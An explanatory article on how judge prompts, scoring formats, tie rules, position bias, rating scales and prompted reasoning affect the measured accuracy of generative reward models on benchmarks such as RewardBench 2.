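# How judge prompts affect the accuracy of generative reward models, and how benchmarks should control for them

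## What is a generative reward model, and what does its prompt contain?

A reward model estimates how good a language model's answers are. Developers use these estimates mainly for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train ChatGPT and Claude, a language model answers many requests, a reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. Reward models also have a simpler use in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers to one request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. In both uses, the reward model's mistakes affect the answers users see. For example, if it overrates answers that sound confident, best-of-N sampling will pick those answers and RLHF will train the language model to write them.

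A generative reward model is a language model that scores answers by writing text. Its prompt contains instructions, in ordinary language, to pick the best of several answers or rate a single one, and software extracts the verdict from its reply. Different instructions can produce different verdicts, so an accuracy figure measures the model and its instructions together. A higher figure may reflect a better model or just a prompt that happened to work better.

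### Scalar and generative models

The older design outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction: developers copy a language model, replace the final layers that produce text with one linear layer, and train the result on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 is

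$P(1 \succ 2) = e^{r_1} / (e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$.

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer people preferred. Here it is 0.31 if they preferred answer 1 and 1.31 if they preferred answer 2. Minimizing this penalty raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, it does not give any single score a meaning on its own. A score of 2 is not a probability that the answer is correct, and it cannot be compared with a 2 from another reward model.

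Such a scalar reward model takes in a request and an answer, with no instruction on how to judge them. Its trained weights determine what it treats as quality. It takes little compute to run, but, as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, its scores don't explain why one answer rated higher than another.

A generative reward model, or judge for short, keeps its text output. The version in *GRAM* (2025) receives an instruction, a request and two answers, and predicts a single label for the better answer. Other judges write an explanation before the verdict. The most common kind, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), is "LLM-as-a-judge", which in its basic form is a general-purpose model that is given a prompt but no special training. Prompting came first. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*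 (2026), developers then fine-tuned models for judging, and more recently they have used reinforcement learning with rewards based on verdicts they can check. Some hybrids write a critique and then output a number through a scalar layer. A trained judge still receives an instruction in its prompt each time it runs.

### The parts of a judge prompt

The judge prompt is everything the judge receives except the material it has to judge. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt of about a hundred words for rating one answer at a time. It also includes a prompt for comparing all the answers at once, and reports the better of the two results for each model. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reprints the rating prompt in full and uses it as the baseline.

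| Part | In the RewardBench 2 rating prompt | What a researcher can change |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "an impartial judge" of an AI assistant's response | No role, a subject expert, a strict examiner |
| Qualities | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | A shorter list, definitions, weights, a separate list for each kind of task |
| Procedure | A short explanation, then the score | Score only, longer reasoning, fixed steps, solving the problem first |
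| Scale | 1 to 10, with no description of the points | Fewer points, a description of each point, a choice between answers in place of a score |
| Output format | A bare number at the very end, without markdown | A letter, a tagged field, structured data |
| Material | The user's query and one response | All the answers together, a reference answer, an example with its score |

This prompt leaves much to the judge. It doesn't define or rank the six qualities, and "such as" makes the list open-ended. The same list applies to a calculus problem and a request for a story, although Lail and Markham observe that a judge of mathematics should put correct reasoning above creativity. The prompt also doesn't explain how a 6 differs from a 7. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* shows a more specific design, in which the user must supply written criteria and a rubric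 sets out the rating scale. One of its sample criteria for summaries, "groundedness", means that the summary contains only information from the source text, a definition a judge could apply almost mechanically.

The order of the parts also matters. A language model generates text from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes first.

Researchers can rarely change one part of a prompt without changing others. Switching from rating to comparison also changes the material shown to the model and the form of the verdict. Adding a rubric makes the prompt longer and usually redefines the scale. When researchers replace a whole prompt and accuracy rises, they learn that the new prompt did better on that test, but little about which part was responsible.

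### Settings outside the wording

Two laboratories can use the same prompt and still run different judges if their settings differ. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. The number of samples is how many times the judge scores the same answer before the scores are averaged. Many current models also have a setting for how much they reason before replying, and every run has a limit on reply length. Lail and Markham used a temperature of 1.0, turned reasoning off, and allowed up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per reply.

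A judge can score the same answer differently from run to run even at a temperature of 0, which should in principle make it repeat itself exactly. At temperature 0, Lail and Markham measured 72.5% accuracy from a single score per answer and 77.1% from the average of eight, whereas eight identical scores would have left the accuracy unchanged. They suspect the variation comes from small arithmetic differences between runs on graphics processors, together with the lack of a fixed random seed.

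A parser then turns the judge's reply into a verdict. Lail and Markham took the last whole number in the reply, and made up to three attempts when a reply did not end in a number from 1 to 10. That rule would record a reply ending in "7/10" as a 10, which is one good reason for the prompt to require a bare number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) instead assigned unreadable replies an arbitrary label through a fixed scrambling rule. Fewer than 0.1% of the judgements needed it, so the choice hardly mattered there. It would matter for a judge that often breaks format, because the accuracy figure would then reflect formatting errors as well as poor judgement.

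Refusals can change the set of test items. A content filter blocked some of Lail and Markham's requests. The blocked requests differed between prompts, so their OpenAI judges scored between about 1,700 and 1,750 items depending on the condition. When they recomputed their main results on the 1,710 items that four runs had in common, no figure moved by more than 0.2 percentage points.

### The test and its labels

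Each item in a reward model benchmark has a prompt (here, the user's request), one response labelled as better, and one or more labelled as worse. The reward model passes an item if it ranks the better response first. Random guessing scores 50% with two responses and 25% with four.

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first general toolkit of this kind. Its core has 2,985 items with two responses each: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. They looked for pairs with a checkable difference, such as a working program and a version with a bug. They tested more than 80 models, and the best scored 89.0, which left little room for improvement. The Stanford AIMS Lab's database of benchmark results now lists RewardBench as saturated and its successor, RewardBench 2, as not saturated.

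RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Items | What the better response does | How the label came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids false statements | Two language models agreed |
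| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Code checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as the case requires | Rubrics and human annotation |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the actual question | Wrong responses answer a subtly altered request |
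| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand |

The meaning of "correct" varies somewhat from row to row. A program can check whether a response meets a spelling constraint. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the responses into accurate and inaccurate, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four, discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, and spot-checked the outcome. Even so, a judge with better factual knowledge than both models would lose points wherever both were wrong, and the test leaves out the items on which they disagreed, which are likely among the most informative.

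Preference accuracy is the share of items on which the judge prefers the response labelled as better. This definition doesn't specify how much credit a judge gets for giving its top score to several responses (the tie rule), or how to average the results. RewardBench 2 gives each domain equal weight in the final score, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. Lail and Markham leave out Ties, weight every item equally, and report 71.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the standard rating prompt. The plain average of their five domain figures is 65.8%. Both figures come from the same verdicts, and they differ by six points because the judge did worst (34.0%) in the smallest domain.

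Gaps of that size are large compared with the differences between models. In Malik and colleagues' results, a small scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, led with 84.1%, and three points separated fifth place (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.5%) from tenth (Claude Opus 4, 76.5%). A prompt that changes a judge's score by three points can therefore change its rank by several places.

Random guessing is also too low a baseline. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) found that the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of RewardBench's pairs. The paper attributes this to an attempt to control for length, which kept the better responses no longer than the worse ones and so replaced the usual bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones. Always picking the shorter response would therefore score close to 60%, so a score of 62% is little evidence that a judge can assess content.

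Accuracy on these tests predicts how well a reward model chooses among answers, but it predicts usefulness in RLHF much less well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.87 with accuracy on RewardBench 2. In RLHF, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and reward models built on a different base model from the language model being trained often did badly whatever their score.

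### Agreement with people, and kappa

Some benchmarks use human votes as the label instead of a checked answer. Accuracy is calculated the same way, but the highest achievable score is lower because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues put that maximum at 60 to 70% on the older preference datasets. A judge that matches 68% of human votes may therefore be close to the best possible result on such data, though 68% would be poor on two-answer arithmetic problems. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* also measures the correlation between the judge's ranking of whole models and the human ranking. LMArena suggests that this correlation may suit a judge used to compare models, while accuracy may suit a judge used in training, which has to rank individual answers.

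Raw agreement can also look impressive for an uninteresting reason. Suppose a person and a judge each choose between answers A and B on 100 pairs, and each picks A 80 times. They both pick A on 66 pairs and both pick B on 6, so they agree on 72%. But two raters who picked A 80% of the time with their eyes shut would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

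κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125.

If both had picked A half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 72% would have given a kappa of 0.44. This is why Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report kappa beside every raw figure in *JudgeSense*. In an earlier version of their benchmark, which they withdrew, the right answer came first in every pair, so a judge that always replied "A" was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

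A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how balanced the answers are. In the example above, it fell from 0.44 to 0.125 only because the answers became lopsided. Kohli avoids kappa for this reason when measuring how much judges share errors. Comparing kappas between datasets with different balances is risky, and readers also need the raw agreement.

The same correction helps compare tests that offer different numbers of answers. A judge that picks the right answer out of four 70% of the time is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. With two answers, it would need 80% accuracy to reach the same point.

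### Accuracy and stability are different properties

Judges also vary in how often their verdicts change when someone rewords the prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measure this with pairs of instructions that request the same decision, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for a yes or no answer. Their score is the share of items on which the judge returns the same verdict under both wordings. The score does not depend on whether the verdicts are correct, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdict both times on every item gets a perfect 1.0.

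A judge can be equally accurate under two prompt wordings and still change many of its verdicts. Suppose it answers yes or no on 100 items and gets 80 right under each wording. If it misses the same 20 items both times, no verdict changes. If it misses 20 entirely different items the second time, 40 verdicts change. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no effect of wording in either case. However, if accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, at least five verdicts in every hundred must have changed.

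Stable verdicts also don't guarantee that a judge responds to the right things. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims but kept the judge's instructions the same. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more certain than the evidence allowed, so the verdict should have changed. Across seven judges, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the style edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim. Overstatement is subtle, and judges may well do better on arithmetic errors or broken code. Still, a researcher who picks the prompt that gives the most stable verdicts could be picking the one that makes the judge least responsive to changes that matter.

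Reliability coefficients from educational testing have a related problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a standard coefficient of 0.52 for a judge, which makes the judge look mediocre. A scorer that made no errors also got 0.52 on the same responses, because the coefficient depended mostly on which responses were in the test.

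## Should the judge compare answers or score them one at a time?

A judge can compare all the candidate answers and pick the best, or score each one without seeing the others. The choice affects how often the judge fails to tell a good answer from a bad one, and which irrelevant features sway it.

### The two formats on a four-answer item

For a RewardBench 2 item with one correct response and three wrong ones, Malik and colleagues' comparison format puts the request and all four responses into a single prompt and asks which response is best. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a prompt of this kind for the benchmark. The judge writes an explanation and ends with a letter from A to D. The instructions require exactly one choice, so ties cannot occur. The judge passes the item if it picks the correct response.

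In the rating format, the judge rates each of the four responses in a separate prompt, which contains the request and that response. Ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the response with the highest rating wins. Because the judge never sees the other responses, it has to place each one on a scale defined only by the prompt. Malik and colleagues observed that judges tend to give several of the four responses the same rating.

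The formats also differ in how many judge calls they need. For four answers, the comparison format takes one call and the rating format takes four. Comparing the four answers in pairs takes six calls, or twelve if the judge sees each pair in both orders. With 16 answers, rating takes 16 calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 240.

### What a tie is worth

Suppose the judge gives the four responses 8, 8, 5 and 3, and the correct response is one of the two with an 8. RewardBench 2 gives the judge half a point. It gives 0.33 if the correct response shares the top score with two others, and 0.25 if all four tie. These are the chances of picking the correct response by breaking the tie at random, as a developer using the scores for best-of-N sampling would have to do. Lail and Markham give no credit for any tie, because they don't want to reward a judge for failing to tell the answers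 apart.

Software can also settle ties by accident. Lail and Markham note that the correct response always comes first in the RewardBench 2 data, and many functions that find the highest number return the first one when there is a tie. A benchmark that used such a function without shuffling the responses would give a full point for the same four scores.

The table applies these rules to two imaginary judges. Out of 100 items, the first judge gives the correct response the sole top score on 60, ties two responses for the top score (8, 8, 5, 3) on 20, and scores a wrong response highest on 20. The second judge gives every response a 7.

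| Tie rule | Credit for 8, 8, 5, 3 | First judge | Judge that always gives 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.5 | 70% | 25% |
| Strict | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| First in the list wins | 1 | 80% | 100% |

Real judges tie often enough for this to matter. In Lail and Markham's baseline, GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% under the strict rule, with a tie rate of 20.4%. If every tie had been between the correct response and one other, partial credit would have raised the score to 81.9%. Averaging eight ratings per response cut the tie rate to 4.5% and raised strict accuracy to 81.5%, or about 83.8% with partial credit under the same assumption. The gain from averaging would then be about 2 points instead of 9.8. The true gain under partial credit is probably between the two, since some ties involve three responses or leave out the correct one. Still, a good part of the reported gain may come from breaking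 ties, which get no credit under the strict rule.

A finer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 chat requests from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same request. Three of the four answers came from the same 70-billion-parameter model, so they were often similar, but the reference scores tied on only 16.1% of pairs. On 99% of requests, at least two answers shared GPT-5's top score, so the strict rule would have given it at most 1% accuracy. With random tie-breaking, it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

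One likely cause is that a decent answer looks good when the judge has no other answer to compare it with. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ratings of single responses cluster at the high end of the scale, with little difference between the better and rejected responses in its test pairs.

### Direct tests of the two formats

Landesberg also ran both formats on the same 7,000 pairs of answers, again with GPT-5. The comparison prompt allowed ties. In the last row of the table, each tie counts as half right, which is the average score from breaking ties at random.

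| | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that ended in a tie | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement counting ties as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

Most of the 20-point gap comes from ties. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had rated equally. It gave equal ratings to both answers in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When asked to compare the answers in these pairs, it chose a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. These are choices between two answers, though, and Landesberg reports that comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four.

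Seeing both answers can help a judge even when it scores each one separately. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, showed judges both answers and asked for a separate grade for each. This improved preference accuracy by up to 18.0% over grading the answers one at a time. It also beat one-at-a-time grading with three graded examples in the prompt, so examples of the scale were not enough to replace seeing the other answer.

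Other tests found no advantage for comparison. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) had models place texts on scales such as how negative a political advertisement is, and one-at-a-time scoring tended to work better. It averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces fractional scores and few ties. The result fits the idea that comparison helps mainly by avoiding ties, although measuring negativity is also a different task from finding the correct answer. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats, even though many of its models gave every reply the same rating, which earned them no credit beyond chance.

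### Style sways comparisons more than ratings

Comparing answers also gives more weight to small differences, including ones unrelated to quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with answers from several models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time when judges compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately. The four judges were open Llama and Qwen models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with more than 70 billion. The rewrites swayed the large models about as easily as the small ones.

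These flips don't show how accurate either format is, because the MT-Bench pairs have no checked right answer. A judge with a coarse scale will also flip less often just because it misses small changes of every kind. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which software could check the answers. Each request came with three formatting instructions, and the judge had to say which answer followed them better. When the worse answer kept its ordinary style, the judge usually identified the better one in both formats. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, accuracy stayed about the same in the rating format but fell sharply in the comparison format, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions.

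The same experiment included pairs in which both answers followed every instruction, so a tie was the right verdict. The judges gave equal ratings to 85 to 93% of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons, even though the prompt allowed ties. Giving equal ratings was correct here, although it greatly hurt GPT-5's performance in Landesberg's test.

For a benchmark item with exactly one correct answer, comparison is suitable because it forces a decision, and the evidence mostly favours it. Rating has a stronger case when answers may be equally good, as in RewardBench 2's Ties domain, or when the judge will supply rewards for training, since those rewards could reinforce an assertive style. Tripathi and colleagues found that rewriting the answers of a leaderboard's three lowest-ranked models in a more assertive style moved the models up considerably under comparison and much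 less under rating.

### Position bias

The order of the answers can also decide a comparison. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 compare answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, on 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the time when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the time when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

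Position bias was worse when the two models were closely matched. When Wang, Li and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions for Vicuna and ChatGPT, but on only 5.0% for Vicuna and Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. Benchmarks with closely matched answers will therefore tend to show more position bias than benchmarks where one answer is clearly better.

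Position bias varies widely among newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. They measured how far each judge's rate was from half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means Qwen chose one position 69% of the time. They turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it and used a single prompt template, so the figures may not hold in other settings.

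This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If a judge wrongly favours the first position on ten pairs and the second on ten others, the gap is zero. The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order changes, counts all twenty. Norman and colleagues measured it for 16 judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Repeating the identical prompt would not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 judges, yet its repeat reliability was 0.992 out of 1.

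A model's position bias can vary with the prompt and dataset. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, the same model favoured the second answer in 83% of the 329 cases where its verdict depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest gap of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test but a strong preference for the second position on the *BayesJudge* summaries. A bias measured with one prompt and dataset is a poor basis for correcting results obtained with another.

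The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. The score then depends on how the benchmark treats pairs where the two verdicts disagree. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 14, and always picks the first answer on the other 16. A benchmark that requires the right verdict in both orders would report 70%, while one that gives half credit for split verdicts would report 78%. Judging each pair once in random order would also give 78% on average, because the judge would be right on about half of the 16. Swapping with half credit therefore makes the score more stable without making the judge more accurate.

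Accuracy can rise when the judge does more than pick an answer. Wang, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer and averaged the scores across both orders in which the answers were shown. With three judgements in each order, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 62.5% of questions, compared with 60.9% for six judgements in a single order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 58.7% and 55.6%. Swapping the order did better than repeating it at the same cost, but on 80 questions these gaps amount to one to three verdicts.

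Four answers have 24 possible orders. A design that needs fewer calls uses only four of them, moving the first answer to the end each time so that every answer appears once in every position. That is still as many calls as rating the four answers separately.

Rating has a subtler order effect. When the prompt lists a description for each score, the judge can favour a score because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, shuffled such lists so that every score appeared equally often in each of five places. An unbiased judge would choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, whereas GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Across the judges tested, reordering the list changed the top-rated answer on 15 to 41% of requests. For the judges that improved with averaging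 over random orders, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

### When verdicts contradict each other

The two formats can give opposite results for the same answers. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) defines two kinds of contradiction and measures how often they occur.

A score-comparison conflict occurs when a judge's separate ratings of two answers disagree with its direct comparison of them. For example, answer X gets 4 and answer Y gets 3, but the judge picks Y or declares a tie when it sees them together. It is also a conflict if the ratings are equal but the comparison has a clear winner. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs with a conflict.

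A transitivity violation involves three answers compared two at a time. In the circular kind, X beats Y and Y beats Z, but X doesn't beat Z. In the other kind, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, but X and Z don't tie. The researchers report the share of sets of four or five answers that contain at least one violation. Larger sets have higher rates partly because they contain more groups of three answers (ten in a set of five, compared with four in a set of four).

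The test used answers to 580 questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a collection of difficult user requests. The table shows each rate before and after applying the remedy that Wang, Song and colleagues propose.

| Judge | Score-comparison conflicts | Violations in sets of four | Violations in sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
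| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

Ties account for much of the high initial rates of contradiction. The original ratings used a 5-point scale, so two answers of slightly different quality could both get a 4, and any preference between them in the comparison then counted as a conflict. Most of the transitivity violations also involved ties. The baseline judged every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts differed, so this usual way of handling position bias produced some of the ties that caused contradictions.

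Some of these patterns are also reasonable. If X is slightly better than Y and Y is slightly better than Z, a judge might call both pairs ties and still see that X is better than Z. That counts as a violation, although each verdict is sensible. A cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, is harder to justify because it leaves no best answer.

The remedy uses the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score or verdict, not just its final answer. For ratings, the judge uses a 100-point scale, and the software averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For comparisons, the software adds each outcome's probabilities from the two answer orders and picks the outcome with the largest total. For example, a judge might give X a probability of 0.70, Y 0.25 and a tie 0.05 when X comes first, then X 0.40, Y 0.55 and a tie 0.05 when Y comes first. The baseline would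 record a tie because the two verdicts differ. The totals are 1.10 for X, 0.80 for Y and 0.10 for a tie, so X wins because the judge was more confident when it chose X than when it chose Y.

Agreement with the human-checked comparisons rose from 72.1% to 78.9% for the smallest Llama model and from 80.4% to 81.6% for the largest. Here too, the baseline lost credit whenever it scored two answers equally and one was clearly better, so tie-breaking probably accounts for part of the gain. The method also needs the judge's internal probabilities, and Norman and colleagues found that most providers of the models they tested do not expose them.

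RewardBench 2's comparison format avoids circular preferences by showing all four answers at once, but how a judge orders two answers can still depend on the others it sees. Tripathi and colleagues asked Llama 3 judges to rank answers A and B alongside a third answer, then replaced the third. When the third answer was listed last, replacing it reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When it was listed first, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A judge that scores answers one at a time cannot make this error, because it never sees the other answers.

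### Choosing the scale

A scale with more points lets a judge make finer distinctions between answers. Wang, Song and colleagues found fewer conflicts between judges' scores and their comparisons as they moved from 5 points to 10 and then 100. The benefit is limited because a judge may not use every point. GPT-5 used only 20 distinct values on a 0 to 100 scale. The number of points can also affect how much the order of the listed scores biases a judge. Xu and colleagues tried lists of two, three, five and nine scores, and five of their six judges showed the least bias with three or five scores.

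In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which scale brings judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is higher or ranks the items differently. Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805).

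The ranking of the scales changed from task to task. The 0 to 10 scale had the lowest agreement with people overall but the highest on MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 for 0 to 5), and the 0 to 100 scale did best on a test of sentence similarity. Each task contributed only 25 items, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. The best scale also depended on the judge. Mistral-7B agreed with people most on 0 to 100, while GPT-4o did slightly better on 0 to 5.

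These results are weak evidence about which scale would make a judge most accurate on a reward model benchmark. Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, on every scale, so they did not test the whole-number ratings that cause so many ties. Their measure of agreement also penalizes differences that don't affect which answer the judge picks. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do gets a lower agreement score, even though it picks the same winners.

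## Does asking the judge to reason first make it more accurate?

The RewardBench 2 prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, and many current models also reason at length before they reply. This long built-in reasoning clearly makes small judges more accurate on mathematics and code. There is weaker evidence that asking for a short explanation in the prompt helps, and doing so sometimes lowers accuracy.

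### Four kinds of reasoning

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers is called chain-of-thought prompting. It can change a verdict because everything the model has already written becomes input for the next word. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from JudgeBench that depended on how many times 7 divides 1 × 2 × … × 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contains a second 7, so the count is 8. One of the two answers missed the extra 7. With long reasoning, the judge worked out 7 + 1 = 8 and picked the right answer. With a short explanation, the same model chose the wrong answer because that answer was more detailed. Once the judge has written 8, it only has to compare that number with the two answers, whereas a judge that wrote no reasoning would have to do the whole calculation internally while producing a single letter.

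An explanation written after the verdict can help a person audit the judge. But Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that this explanation depends on the verdict already chosen and does not reflect how likely the other verdicts were. They suggest having the judge write a separate explanation for each possible verdict.

Some prompts also list the steps the judge should follow. The best-known early example is G-Eval, a 2023 method in which GPT-4 turned a task description and a criterion into a list of evaluation steps, then followed the list to score a text. The steps control what the judge checks, but it can still carry out a check incorrectly.

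Developers build reasoning into a model by training it to work through problems at length before replying, usually in a separate part of the output. Turning this reasoning on or off need not change the judge prompt. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) varies prompted and built-in reasoning separately. It changes the instructions for Qwen-2.5-14B, which has no built-in reasoning, and the effort setting for GPT-OSS-20B, which does.

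Comparisons between these kinds of reasoning often change other variables too. *SLMJury* (2026) tests a one-word verdict limited to 10 tokens, and a step-by-step verdict and built-in reasoning each limited to 8,192. The one-word prompt also tells the judge to look only at the final answer, and built-in reasoning runs at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0. Models that always reason cannot take the one-word test because they use up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

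### Short explanations can hide small preferences

When a judge is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software usually keeps only the score the judge writes, which at temperature 0 is the most likely one. If the software can read the probabilities, it can use the mean score instead, weighted by probability as in *TrustJudge*:

mean = Σ s × p(s).

Suppose a judge rates two answers on a scale of 1 to 9 with these probabilities:

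| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7.3 |
| Answer Y | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

The most likely score is 7 for both, so the judge records a tie. The means show that it leaned towards X.

Now suppose the judge first writes a short explanation for each answer, and both explanations describe a good answer with small flaws. The probability of a 7 might rise to 0.98 for X and 0.97 for Y, with the rest on 8. The means become 7.02 and 7.03. The judge now favors Y instead of X, by a margin that may reflect only the wording of the explanations.

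Wang, Zhang and Choi found this narrowing in real judges. When GPT-4o rated responses on RewardBench using a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its probability distribution over scores was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points with one.

They then measured RewardBench accuracy with and without a short explanation, and the table shows the change from adding one. In the comparison column, the judge saw each pair in both orders, and the software combined the probabilities. Ties earned half credit.

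| Judge | Rating, most likely score | Rating, mean score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 87.4 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 → 69.6 | 79.3 → 72.7 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 → 60.4 | 72.1 → 63.8 | 59.1 → 63.9 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 → 64.3 | 75.2 → 64.6 | 48.8 → 69.7 |

For ratings, asking for an explanation first lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points with the most likely score and 6.5 points with the mean score. The drop was larger with the mean because it uses small differences in probability that the explanation removes. In comparisons, the three small judges were more accurate with an explanation. Prometheus-2-7B scored below chance without one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly on RewardBench but rose from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench.

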